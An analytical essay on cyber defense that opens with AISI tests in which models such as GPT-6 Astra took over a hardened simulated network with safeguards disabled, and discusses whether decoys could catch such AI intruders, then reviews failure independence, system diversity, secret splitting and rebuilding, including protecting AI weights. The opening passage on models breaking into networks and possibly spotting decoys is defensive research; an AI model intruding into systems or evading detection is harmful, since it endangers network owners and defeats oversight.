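The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown how far current models can get when nobody is defending a network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without a login and had to take administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

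Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

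It is unclear whether the Zero Energy cyber range contained decoys. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives an incomplete list of its protections, which includes single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated endpoint protection, but not decoys. Even if the range did contain decoys, nobody would have acted on their alerts, because it had no security team and no human or AI incident response. The result is strong evidence that good preventive controls may not keep out the best models, but not that those models can evade decoys.

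The long runs suggest an opportunity for defenders, because the models spent hours testing hypotheses and any of those tests could have touched a well-placed decoy. GPT-6 Astra, which broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, touched a canary in all ten of its runs on Tracebit's network and reached no objective there. Refusals probably don't explain that failure, because only two of the 60 baseline runs failed. But Tracebit's October tests stopped after two hours, and if the later tests did too, the model had far less time than it needed on Zero Energy. With more time, it might also have worked out which assets were fake.

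AISI could test this directly by adding decoys to half of its runs and ending a run some minutes after the first alert, to represent a defender who responds. Researchers can run a model 100 times with no memory of earlier runs, which they can't do with a state hacking team. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 100 runs would cost roughly $17,000 in model usage.

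## Do independently built versions of a program fail independently?

The value of diversity as a defense depends on how often separately built components share a weakness. Much of the best evidence comes from research on accidental failures, where engineers have studied this question since the 1970s under the name N-version programming.

In an approach that the computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis developed at UCLA, several teams write a program from one specification without consulting each other. Every version runs on each input, and a voter compares the outputs and passes on the majority's answer. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, also calls for rules that isolate the teams, protocols for any communication, and explicit requirements for diversity.

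If two versions each fail on a random input with probability *p*, and their failures are independent, both fail on it with probability *p*². *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) gives the example of two versions that each fail once in 1,000 uses. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same use only once in a million. With three such versions and a majority vote, the system would fail when at least two versions did, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about three in a million.

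Some engineers concluded that individual versions did not need to be especially good, and one suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control parts of its wings, and Swedish railways used a pair to control signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar points, checks 15 geometric conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size), and determines whether to launch an interceptor.

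The students worked separately and could not discuss the project with each other. Each received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program so that a common set would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a "gold" program, which had already run on several million test cases. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

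The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07 percent, and the worst program failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. But they often failed together:

| Versions that failed on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

Two or more versions failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, the expected number of such inputs would have been about 126, with a standard deviation of about 11. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations higher (z = 100.51), and a z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence. At least three versions failed on each of 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one such input expected under independence at the same rates.

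Versions from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so bad habits learned at the same university don't explain the result. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program had to use. More than one programmer also checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

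Knight and Leveson suggested that these mistakes arose because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was the cause, since other researchers had already used it and they had corrected its ambiguities.

### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly. They argued that the programs were small class assignments, with too little testing and no prescribed method of development. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. They found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, and another pair among the five faults that later testing uncovered.

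In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no published test of independence for the UCLA programs, which had run on only 1,000 simulated inputs. If those programs were as reliable as the ones in the 1986 experiment, 1,000 inputs would have caused less than one failure per program, far too few to measure how failures overlap. Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA teams had less freedom to differ, because their 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in detail.

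The strongest part of the reply was a second experiment that reached the same conclusion. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes a NASA project in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs. The researchers included both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly. They ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would produce fewer shared failures, but they had no controlled comparison to show it.

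Voting can improve reliability even when versions do not fail independently. In the 1986 experiment, a vote among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 7 in 10,000 to 4 in 100,000, roughly an 18-fold improvement. Independent failures would have reduced it to about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the system's safety.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as failure. One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voter passes on a wrong answer only if several versions make the same mistake, since otherwise it can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has failed. That is certainly true of an aircraft's flight controls, but less clearly true of a server holding secrets, whose owner might prefer that it stop when its versions disagree.

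### Why separate teams still fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically why we should expect versions to share failures, even if the teams have no contact. Suppose many teams could write the program, and let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's version fails on input *x*. θ is close to zero for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

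1. Choose two versions at random. On a particular input *x*, each fails with probability θ(*x*), and the choices are independent, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
2. Average over all the inputs that the program will receive. The probability that one version fails is E[θ], and the probability that both fail is E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ is defined as Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

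E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right, *p*², is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. So when inputs differ in difficulty, two versions fail together more often, on average, than they would if they failed independently.

For example, suppose 10 percent of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.1, and the rest never cause a failure. A single version fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail with probability 0.01² = 0.0001. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as high. If one version has failed, the input must have been hard, so the other version's chance of failing is 10 percent instead of 1 percent.

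Correlated failures also reduce the benefit of majority voting. In this example, three versions with a majority vote would fail on 0.28 percent of inputs, compared with 0.03 percent if their failures were independent and 1 percent for a single version.

Adding versions helps, but it can take many more than would be needed if they failed independently. In one distribution that Eckhardt and Lee invented as an illustration, a single version fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. Getting below one failure in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but takes 17 under this distribution. If more than half of all teams would get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote on that input more likely to be wrong.

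The result is an average over possible pairs of versions. A particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs, but an engineer would have to know this in advance to rely on it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption for extremely reliable systems. At one failure per billion hours, testers would need more than 100,000 years of running time, on average, to see one.

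### Choosing methods that fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same population of programmers and methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by deliberately different methods. Inputs that are hard for method A may be easy for method B, so each method has its own function, θ_A(*x*) or θ_B(*x*). The probability that one version of each kind fails is

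E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance, and unlike a variance it can be negative. It is positive if both methods tend to struggle with the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. In the earlier example, suppose that each method still finds 10 percent of inputs hard, but that they aren't necessarily the same inputs:

| Share of all inputs that are hard for both methods | Covariance | Probability that both versions fail |
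|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (complete overlap) | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| 5 percent | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| 1 percent | 0 | 0.0001 |
| None | −0.0001 | 0 |

Diversity can therefore do better than independence. Littlewood and Strigini report that experimenters have achieved this with different ways of *finding* software faults, though not with different versions of a program. It is easier to see why one testing method misses what another catches than to predict which inputs a programming team will get wrong.

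Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between keeping teams apart, forcing them to use different methods, and "tailored" diversity, where the designer chooses components whose known weaknesses do not overlap. They apply the formula to intrusion detectors. The two detectors that perform best individually may not be the best pair, because they might miss the same attacks. A weaker detector that catches what the best one misses could be a better addition. To choose well, the defender needs detection rates for each type of attack as well as an overall average.

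### Versions written by AI models

Cost was always an obstacle to N-version programming because an organization had to pay for the same program several times. Language models can now write dozens of versions cheaply. It is unclear whether using different models gives the kind of diversity Littlewood and Miller had in mind or just more samples from nearly the same population.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of these, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. But 429 inputs caused two or more versions to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently (z = 29.2).

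Most of the faulty programs shared a geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions involve the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger if the points are almost in a line. Changing the programming language often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both versions failed at least once, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

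Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because voting among three versions lowered the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for a single version to 131. That comparison makes voting look somewhat better than it is, because one bad version failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-version average would have been about 173. The published totals also imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. Voting can't correct those failures if at least two of the three versions come from that group, which happens in 31 percent of all possible trios.

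*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 224 programming-contest problems. Voting among five versions achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24 percent when all five came from the same model. Using different programming languages helped less than using different models, and asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Even the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, lower than the 0.98 its stronger member scored alone.

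Failures overlapped even more on boundary cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. This is a bad sign for security because attackers often try extreme inputs. However, the models in this experiment were mostly small or already dated, and contest problems are much simpler than most software an intruder would attack.

It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often. Models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, also made more similar errors. Both results could be right, since the two studies measured different things, but together they give little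 reason to expect that better models will solve the problem of shared failures.

Error correlations can be very high in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. This number probably doesn't apply to code, because an unexpected event makes every well-informed forecaster wrong in the same direction, while programmers can make many different mistakes.

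Security flaws seem to recur across models. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), researchers gave three models identical prompts for tools such as email senders and web scrapers. The same vulnerabilities appeared whichever model wrote the code, and only three were unique to one model. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) lists the ten most common types of weakness in code from each of eight models. Together, the lists contain only 11 different types out of a possible 80. But two programs can share a type of weakness, such as failing to check a file path, and still require different attacks to exploit it.

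### When an attacker chooses the input

The failure rates so far are for inputs chosen without hostile intent. An attacker looks for inputs that cause failures and can reuse them. In the worked example, a random input makes both versions fail with probability 0.001. An attacker who tries only hard inputs has a 0.01 chance each time, and about a 95 percent chance of finding a shared failure within 300 attempts if the outcomes on different inputs are independent. Security therefore depends mostly on whether a shared flaw exists and how hard it is to find, and it helps little that ordinary use would almost never trigger the flaw.

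The experiment with coding agents shows how large the difference can be. Shared failures occurred on only 419 of the random inputs, or 0.04 percent. But someone who knew one of those inputs could defeat at least 18 of the 48 versions, or 37.5 percent, and at least 31 percent of the voting trios, so voting would have given hardly any protection. These failures were wrong answers in a geometry program, not security holes, but the same arithmetic would apply to a vulnerability shared by 18 of 48 versions.

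Random testing is also unlikely to reveal such a flaw. If one input in a trillion triggers it, a million random tests have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. An attacker who can read the program may be able to work out the right input.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability is still the right tool for thinking about attacks, because a defender doesn't know what the attacker knows or when the next successful attack will come. But they acknowledge that an intrusion changes the odds of the next one, since attackers may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until somebody fixes it. They also note that the extra work diversity creates depends on the attack. An attacker has to guess each password separately if several servers have different, well-chosen ones, but if all the servers contain the same back door, attacking the second takes almost no additional effort.

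AI is probably making shared flaws easier to find. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that AI tools increasingly discover unknown vulnerabilities even in code that experts have tested heavily. An attacker may not even need the code if AI wrote the software. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) presents a table that links visible features of an application, such as a login page or a file upload, to flaws that a particular model tends to put in the hidden parts. An attacker who can tell which model wrote an application could use the table to decide what to try first.

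Defenders can respond by designing the differences themselves. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans, Knight and colleagues, proposes running automatically altered copies of one program on the same inputs and watching for any difference in behavior. The copies are built so that certain attacks cannot succeed on all of them. For example, one copy might use only memory addresses that begin with 0 and the other only addresses that begin with 1. An attack that depends on a fixed address can then work on at most one copy. The other will probably crash, and the system can stop before the attacker gets further.

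This is close to Littlewood and Strigini's tailored diversity, and for that class of attack it doesn't depend on luck or on keeping the addresses secret. The attacker must also defeat every copy with the same input, which wouldn't be necessary against two servers that the attacker could reach separately. But it protects only against the kinds of attack the designer anticipated. If the original program fails to check whether a user has permission to read a file, both copies will return the file and the monitor will detect no difference.

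## Does a mix of different systems slow an intruder or give more ways in?

Few organizations will pay for several versions of one program, but most can buy different products, use several suppliers, or let software randomize each copy. Whether this slows an intruder depends on how the organization connects the systems. It can slow an intruder who has to break into all of them, but one who needs only a single system can pick the weakest.

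| Kind of diversity | What the attacker has to redo | What often stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Different operating systems | Find a flaw and write an exploit for each system | Applications, network protocols, borrowed code |
| Different suppliers | Compromise a second supplier, or find a flaw in a second product | Components that both suppliers get from a third |
| Randomized builds | Work out the memory layout of each copy | The underlying flaw |
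| Moving target defense | Find the target again after each move | The target's software, and the directory that tells legitimate users where it went |

A mix of systems makes little difference if administrators log in to all of them with the same accounts, because an intruder can then use one stolen login instead of several exploits.

### Flaws that operating systems share

*Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examines entries in the US National Vulnerability Database from 1994 to 2011 for 11 operating systems. It focuses on services that run on several servers at once and keep working if a minority fail. If the servers share no flaws, an attacker must find a different flaw in each, and a vendor may patch the first before the attacker finds the last.

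| Pair | Flaws in each | Shared flaws | Shared flaws on a stripped-down, isolated server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 | 495 and 560 | 265 | 85 |
| Debian and Red Hat (both Linux) | 213 and 444 | 66 | 13 |
| OpenBSD and Windows 2003 | 153 and 560 | 2 | 2 |
| NetBSD and Ubuntu | 143 and 90 | 0 | 0 |

The last column leaves out flaws in bundled applications and flaws that an attacker can't exploit over a network. With those excluded, 18 of the 55 possible pairs had no flaws in common, compared with 9 when every flaw counts. (These numbers are from the paper's table; its text gives 21 and 11.) Removing unnecessary software therefore makes systems more different from each other, as well as giving an attacker fewer flaws to use.

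Only seven flaws affected four or more of the stripped-down systems. The most widespread flaw affected how six systems handled network connections, but an attacker could use it only to interrupt service. Another flaw, in software that looks up internet addresses, affected five systems, which led Garcia and colleagues to warn against running the same server program on every operating system.

These counts are probably too low for Linux. Gorbenko, Romanovsky and colleagues point out in *From Analysing Operating System Vulnerabilities to Designing Multiversion Intrusion-Tolerant Architectures* (2019) that the database lists the Linux kernel, the core of the system, as a separate product. With kernel flaws included, they found 155 flaws that Ubuntu and Red Hat shared between 2012 and 2017, whereas Garcia and colleagues had found 28 over their whole period. Windows shared none with the other five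 systems in the 2019 study.

An organization also gains little diversity by running old and new releases side by side. Of 63 flaws recorded in what was then the newest version of Apple's macOS, 62 were also in a version five years older.

Mixing unrelated families, such as Windows and Linux, would be safest. But Gorbenko and colleagues note that this causes compatibility problems, so designers often stay within one family, where systems share flaws. Both studies also count only reported flaws, and an APT may have found others. The counts could also overstate how much work an attacker saves, because a shared flaw may still require a different exploit on each system.

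Garcia later worked on Lazarus, a system that manages this kind of diversity automatically. According to *PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026), Lazarus monitors vulnerability databases, quarantines a server that has become vulnerable, and patches it before letting it return. *Diverse Intrusion-tolerant Systems* (Henriques, Bessani and Neves) describes a manager of the same type. It continuously calculates the risk that the current servers will fail together and, when the risk rises, replaces one with a server chosen to be as independent of the others as possible. The paper also reports combinations of operating systems that shared no known flaws for several years. This approach is useful against attackers who exploit flaws soon after publication. It helps less against an attacker with an unpublished flaw, because the databases don't list it.

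### Three platforms and one secret

Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any one of three platforms, and that the outcomes are independent. If each platform has a full copy of a secret, the attacker needs only one success, so the probability of theft is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent.

If the defender splits the secret so that an attacker needs all three pieces, the probability is

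0.1³ = 0.1 percent.

The platforms are the same in both cases. But splitting the secret has a drawback, because the owner needs the pieces too. The table is based on the assumption that an attacker who breaks into a platform can either steal what is there or shut it down.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance that the owner loses access |
|---|---|---|
| One platform | 10% | 10% |
| Full copies on three identical platforms, one flaw breaks all | 10% | 10% |
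| Full copies on three different platforms | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Three pieces, all needed | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Three pieces, any two enough | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The second and third rows have the same number of copies and differ only in whether the platforms are different. Using different platforms nearly triples the risk of theft but almost eliminates the risk of losing access. Requiring any two of three pieces is a reasonable compromise because it reduces both risks.

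Gorbenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in real vulnerability data. They considered a service that sends each request to several servers with different versions of Linux, compares the answers and passes on the majority's. To stop a three-server service, an attacker needs a flaw that all three share. To make it give a false answer, the attacker needs one that any two share. But to steal data, any flaw that exposes data on any server is enough. They counted the remotely exploitable flaws that would serve each purpose:

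| Servers | Stopping the service | Corrupting answers | Stealing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu only | 496 | 335 | 336 |
| Red Hat only | 354 | 267 | 275 |
| Novell only | 145 | 91 | 99 |
| Novell and Red Hat | 46 | 91 | 329 |
| All three | 24 | 99 | 577 |

With all three systems, an attacker could use 577 flaws to steal data, about 2.4 times the average for one system and nearly six times the number for Novell. These flaws were not all open at the same time, and their number does not measure the probability of theft. The study assumes that the attacker can reach the servers only through the component that compares their answers, and gets one attempt before the defender cleans a compromised server. An intruder already inside the network might be able to attack each server directly.

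Shared flaws affect a split secret much more than a copied one. Suppose each platform still has a 10 percent chance of being breached, but a single flaw has a 2 percent chance of breaking all three. The probability of stealing a secret split three ways rises from 0.1 percent to about 2.1 percent, roughly 20 times as high. If each platform holds a full copy, the probability falls slightly, to 24 percent. The benefit depends on the platforms not failing together, as with independently written programs.

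How the data is split also affects what a thief can learn. With the fragmentation that SP 800-172 suggests, a thief who compromises one component can read the part stored there, but in secret sharing, each piece looks like random data until the thief has enough of them. For example, a computer can create two random strings as long as the secret and combine both with the secret to make a third. Anyone with all three strings can recover the secret, but any two reveal nothing about it.

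Somebody eventually has to use the secret, and a machine that reassembles it becomes a single target again. Defenders can avoid this for cryptographic keys by using threshold cryptography, in which several machines jointly sign or decrypt data without putting the whole key in one place. This doesn't solve the problem for a document that a person needs to read. Gorbenko and colleagues mention threshold cryptography as a way to improve confidentiality in their design, but do not include it in their analysis.

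### How much randomization adds

A second operating system forces an attacker to write a second exploit, which then works on every machine running that system. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) can make the attacker repeat some work on every machine, because each one has a different memory layout.

The amount of work an attacker must do depends on the number of possible memory layouts. In 2004, Hovav Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server on a 32-bit Linux machine that had 65,536 possible positions for the code they needed. The server restarted its crashed processes with the same layout, so the researchers could keep guessing until they succeeded, which took 216 seconds on average. At that speed, breaking into 1,000 such machines one after another would take about 60 hours, although an attacker could work on many at once.

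Modern 64-bit systems have room for many more positions. With 28 random bits instead of 16, the same attack would take about ten days on average and cause more than 100 million crashes, which a defender should notice. Attackers therefore usually look for a second flaw that reveals an address, so they don't need to guess. ASLR also does nothing to stop an intruder who has a valid password or who exploits a flaw that lets users read files they shouldn't.

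Vogel and colleagues make a related criticism of randomization, that it can hide a vulnerability but not remove it. Their own system prompts language models to rewrite parts of a program without changing its behavior. It changed up to 65 percent of the code in programs that keep replicated servers in agreement. In a small trial, the models also fixed three known flaws without being told about them. Three selected examples can't establish a success rate, and a rewrite can introduce new flaws. Vogel and colleagues test only that the code and the compiled programs differ, and leave open whether versions from different models would fail independently.

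### Moving the target

Moving target defense also gives limited protection against an attacker who guesses addresses. If a server stays at one of *N* addresses, an attacker who tries them in turn needs about *N*/2 attempts on average. Even if the server moves to a random address after every attempt, the average only doubles to *N*.

With 65,536 possible addresses and 1,000 attempts a second, an attacker would find a stationary server in about 33 seconds on average. Moving it once an hour would barely slow the search. With a far larger range of addresses, a blind search would be hopeless even if the server never moved.

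Moving a server is more useful when the attacker has to return. An intruder may map a network on Monday and attack on Thursday, after the server has moved and the map is out of date. Searching again may also expose the intruder, though Ross and colleagues give no test results for this. However, legitimate users need a way to find the server after it moves, such as a directory, and an intruder on an employee's laptop can often use the same directory to follow every move.

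When a defender moves a running virtual machine to different hardware, any malicious code inside it moves too, so the intruder keeps their foothold. Starting a fresh copy elsewhere can remove the foothold, but only because the copy is clean, not because it runs in a new location.

### The monoculture argument

The best-known argument for diversity concerned a whole society's computers. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly was itself a security risk because one attack could disrupt critical infrastructure everywhere. They compared it to the danger of planting a single crop and concluded that "the goal must be to break the monoculture" (quoted in *The Cost of Principle*, 2003). They also called for government intervention, as the digital-rights group EDRi reported.

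Daniel Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security company @stake over the report, which the company said he had published without its approval. He later debated Microsoft's chief security strategist, Scott Charney (Fisher, 2004, *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*). *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003) agreed that the monoculture was a global risk but called the paper "strangely unsatisfactory". Garcia and colleagues later noted that most work advocating diversity for security, including Geer's report, did not test empirically whether diversity worked.

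CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Geer felt "total vindication" when Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would randomize its code. The decision supports his view that identical copies are dangerous, but it also weakens the case for having several vendors, since one vendor can provide some diversity within its own product. Geer thought the risks of the monoculture had not changed.

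The argument for diversity is strongest against a worm, which spreads automatically to every machine with the same flaw. A society can limit that damage if different companies choose different operating systems, even if each company uses only one. This does little for a company that an APT has targeted, because the intruder only has to break what that company runs. SP 800-172 calls for diversity within a contractor's own systems, so the justification has to be that diversity helps contain an intruder there.

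A shared component can cause widespread damage even without an attacker. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update for Falcon, its intrusion detection software. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so the error crashed entire machines, many of which needed repair by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Market share is therefore a poor guide to this kind of risk if the organizations that society most depends on all buy the same product.

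CrowdStrike's faulty update did not crash computers running Linux or macOS, so a second operating system would have kept part of a company working, as would a second security product on some of the Windows machines. A cheaper option is to install updates in stages, which makes machines differ for a few hours. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after about 78 minutes, so machines scheduled to receive it later that day would not have crashed. But delaying updates also leaves machines without protection against new attacks for longer.

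### What the extra systems cost

Every additional platform needs its own patches, settings and monitoring, and people who understand it. In the 2025 draft of SP 800-172, NIST warns that the added complexity and management work "could ultimately lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations." The extra components may also have their own vulnerabilities. Diversity is optional in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and is not in the low, moderate or high baseline, according to CSF Tools' *SC-29*.

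In the three-platform example, these costs matter most when each platform holds a full copy. Suppose a security team does each job less well because it has to look after three platforms, and the chance of a break-in rises from 10 to 15 percent per platform. The probability of theft would rise from 27 to 39 percent with full copies, but would still be only 0.3 percent with a secret split three ways. To make full copies on three platforms as safe from theft as one copy on a single platform with a 10 percent chance of a break-in, the team would have to reduce that chance to about 3.5 percent on each of the three.

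Organizations can get more protection from a second product by placing it behind the first. Ross and colleagues give the example of a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into a company's network, that runs inside another vendor's VPN. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of failing, an attacker has a 1 percent chance of getting through both. If the company instead offers the two VPNs as alternative ways in, perhaps because two departments prefer different vendors, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one fails. An inventory would list two different products in either case. The same team still has to maintain both VPNs, and when one runs inside the other, an outage of either would block staff.

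### What could a cluster of identical processors vary?

A large AI cluster is close to a monoculture by design. Training divides one model among thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, so engineers want the processors to run at the same speed with the same software. Mixing processor types within a job would slow it down and require separately tuned code for each type. Replacing half of the processors with another type just to make an attack harder is unrealistic.

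A large model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) may be spread over many processors, like the split secret, but those processors have the same firmware and drivers, and usually the same administrators. An exploit that works on one will probably work on all, so stealing every piece is about as likely as stealing one. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't solve this, because the processors need usable weights while the model runs.

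The operator has more freedom with the machines around the processors. Outgoing data could pass through two gateways from different vendors, one after the other. Two machines with unrelated operating systems and different administrators could each hold part of the key that unlocks the stored weights. The operator can also turn on memory randomization on the ordinary computers that control the processors, and install firmware and driver updates on a small group of machines first. These measures barely affect the main calculation, and most of them use existing products.

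Some AI developers run models on more than one family of chips because of price or supply. This protects the service if one family fails, but if each cluster has a full copy of the weights, a thief can choose which cluster to attack. If each cluster has an independent 10 percent chance of being broken into, adding a second cluster raises the probability of theft from 10 to 19 percent.

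## Does regular rebuilding remove an intruder?

Identical machines are hard to diversify, but they are relatively easy to rebuild because one clean copy works for all of them. Rebuilding a machine removes an intruder's changes only from the parts the defender replaces. It doesn't recover stolen data or close the hole the intruder came through.

Scheduled rebuilds are attractive mainly because they work even when nobody suspects an intrusion. NIST has emphasized this advantage more strongly since 2021. In the 2025 draft, Ross and colleagues warn that knowing in advance whether a compromise has occurred may be "difficult or impossible".

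### From reimaging to self-cleansing servers

The simplest method is reimaging, in which an administrator erases a machine's disk and reinstalls everything from a stored copy, or image. If the image is older than the latest patches, the rebuild brings old flaws back. The image must also be out of the intruder's reach, so Ross and colleagues suggest keeping it on write-once media or offline.

Many online services use immutable infrastructure, which means that engineers never alter a running server. To install a patch, they build a new image, start new servers from it, send traffic to them and delete the old ones. Any change to the programs on a running server is therefore suspicious.

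Replacing servers this often is practical only if the process is mostly automated. With infrastructure as code, engineers write files that describe the servers, network connections and permissions they want, and a tool builds them from the files. Replacing a hundred servers then takes little more effort than replacing one. But an intruder who can edit those files can add a back door to every server the tool builds from then on.

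Containers allow smaller parts of a system to be replaced. A container packages one program with the files it needs, starts within seconds, and may exist for only a single task. However, containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system. An intruder who breaks out of a container and into the machine itself can stay there while thousands of containers are replaced.

Researchers had explored very frequent rebuilding before most of these tools were common. In the early 2000s, Yih Huang and Arun Sood at George Mason University proposed self-cleansing intrusion tolerance, which treats every server as compromised once it has been online for a while:

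1. A virtual server starts from a clean image and handles requests for a fixed time, perhaps one minute.
2. A controller takes it offline, and another clean server takes over.
3. The controller restores the used server from the image and returns it to the pool.

If each server spends one minute online and two minutes being restored, the defender needs three servers for every one in use. The servers must not be able to influence the controller that rotates them, or an intruder could switch off the rotation. The method suits a website that answers short requests, but it is much harder to apply to a database, whose contents must outlast any one server.

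Proactive recovery extends the idea to services that run on several servers. Around 2000, Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov designed a system in which 3*f* + 1 servers keep giving correct answers while an attacker controls up to *f* of them. The system also restores each server regularly, so the attacker has to take over more than *f* servers within one recovery window instead of gradually over months.

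Suppose an intruder has a 1 percent chance per week of taking over each of four servers, and that these chances are independent. The service fails when the intruder controls two. If nobody cleans the servers, the service has about a 54 percent chance of failing within a year. If the defender cleans all four at the end of each week, the chance is about 3 percent.

Those numbers depend heavily on the servers not sharing flaws. If all four have the same flaw, an intruder who knows it can take them over in one afternoon, and again after every rebuild. Rebuilding therefore works better combined with diversity, as in systems like Lazarus that can replace a vulnerable server with a different one. The recovery schedule also needs protection. Paulo Sousa and colleagues later pointed out that an attacker who can delay recoveries or slow a server's clock may gain enough time to take over the others.

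An intruder keeps any data they copied from a server after it is cleaned, but proactive secret sharing can make some of that data useless. If the defender has split a secret into three random-looking strings, as in the earlier example, they can periodically combine each string with a new random one, choosing the three additions so that they cancel out. The secret stays the same, but strings stolen before a change can't be combined with strings stolen after it to recover the secret. The defender must also delete the old strings, including any in backups.

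### How soon can the intruder return?

Suppose the defender rebuilds a machine every *T* days and the intruder needs *r* days to get back in. During each cycle the intruder is absent for *r* days and present for the remaining *T* − *r*, so the fraction of time with a foothold is

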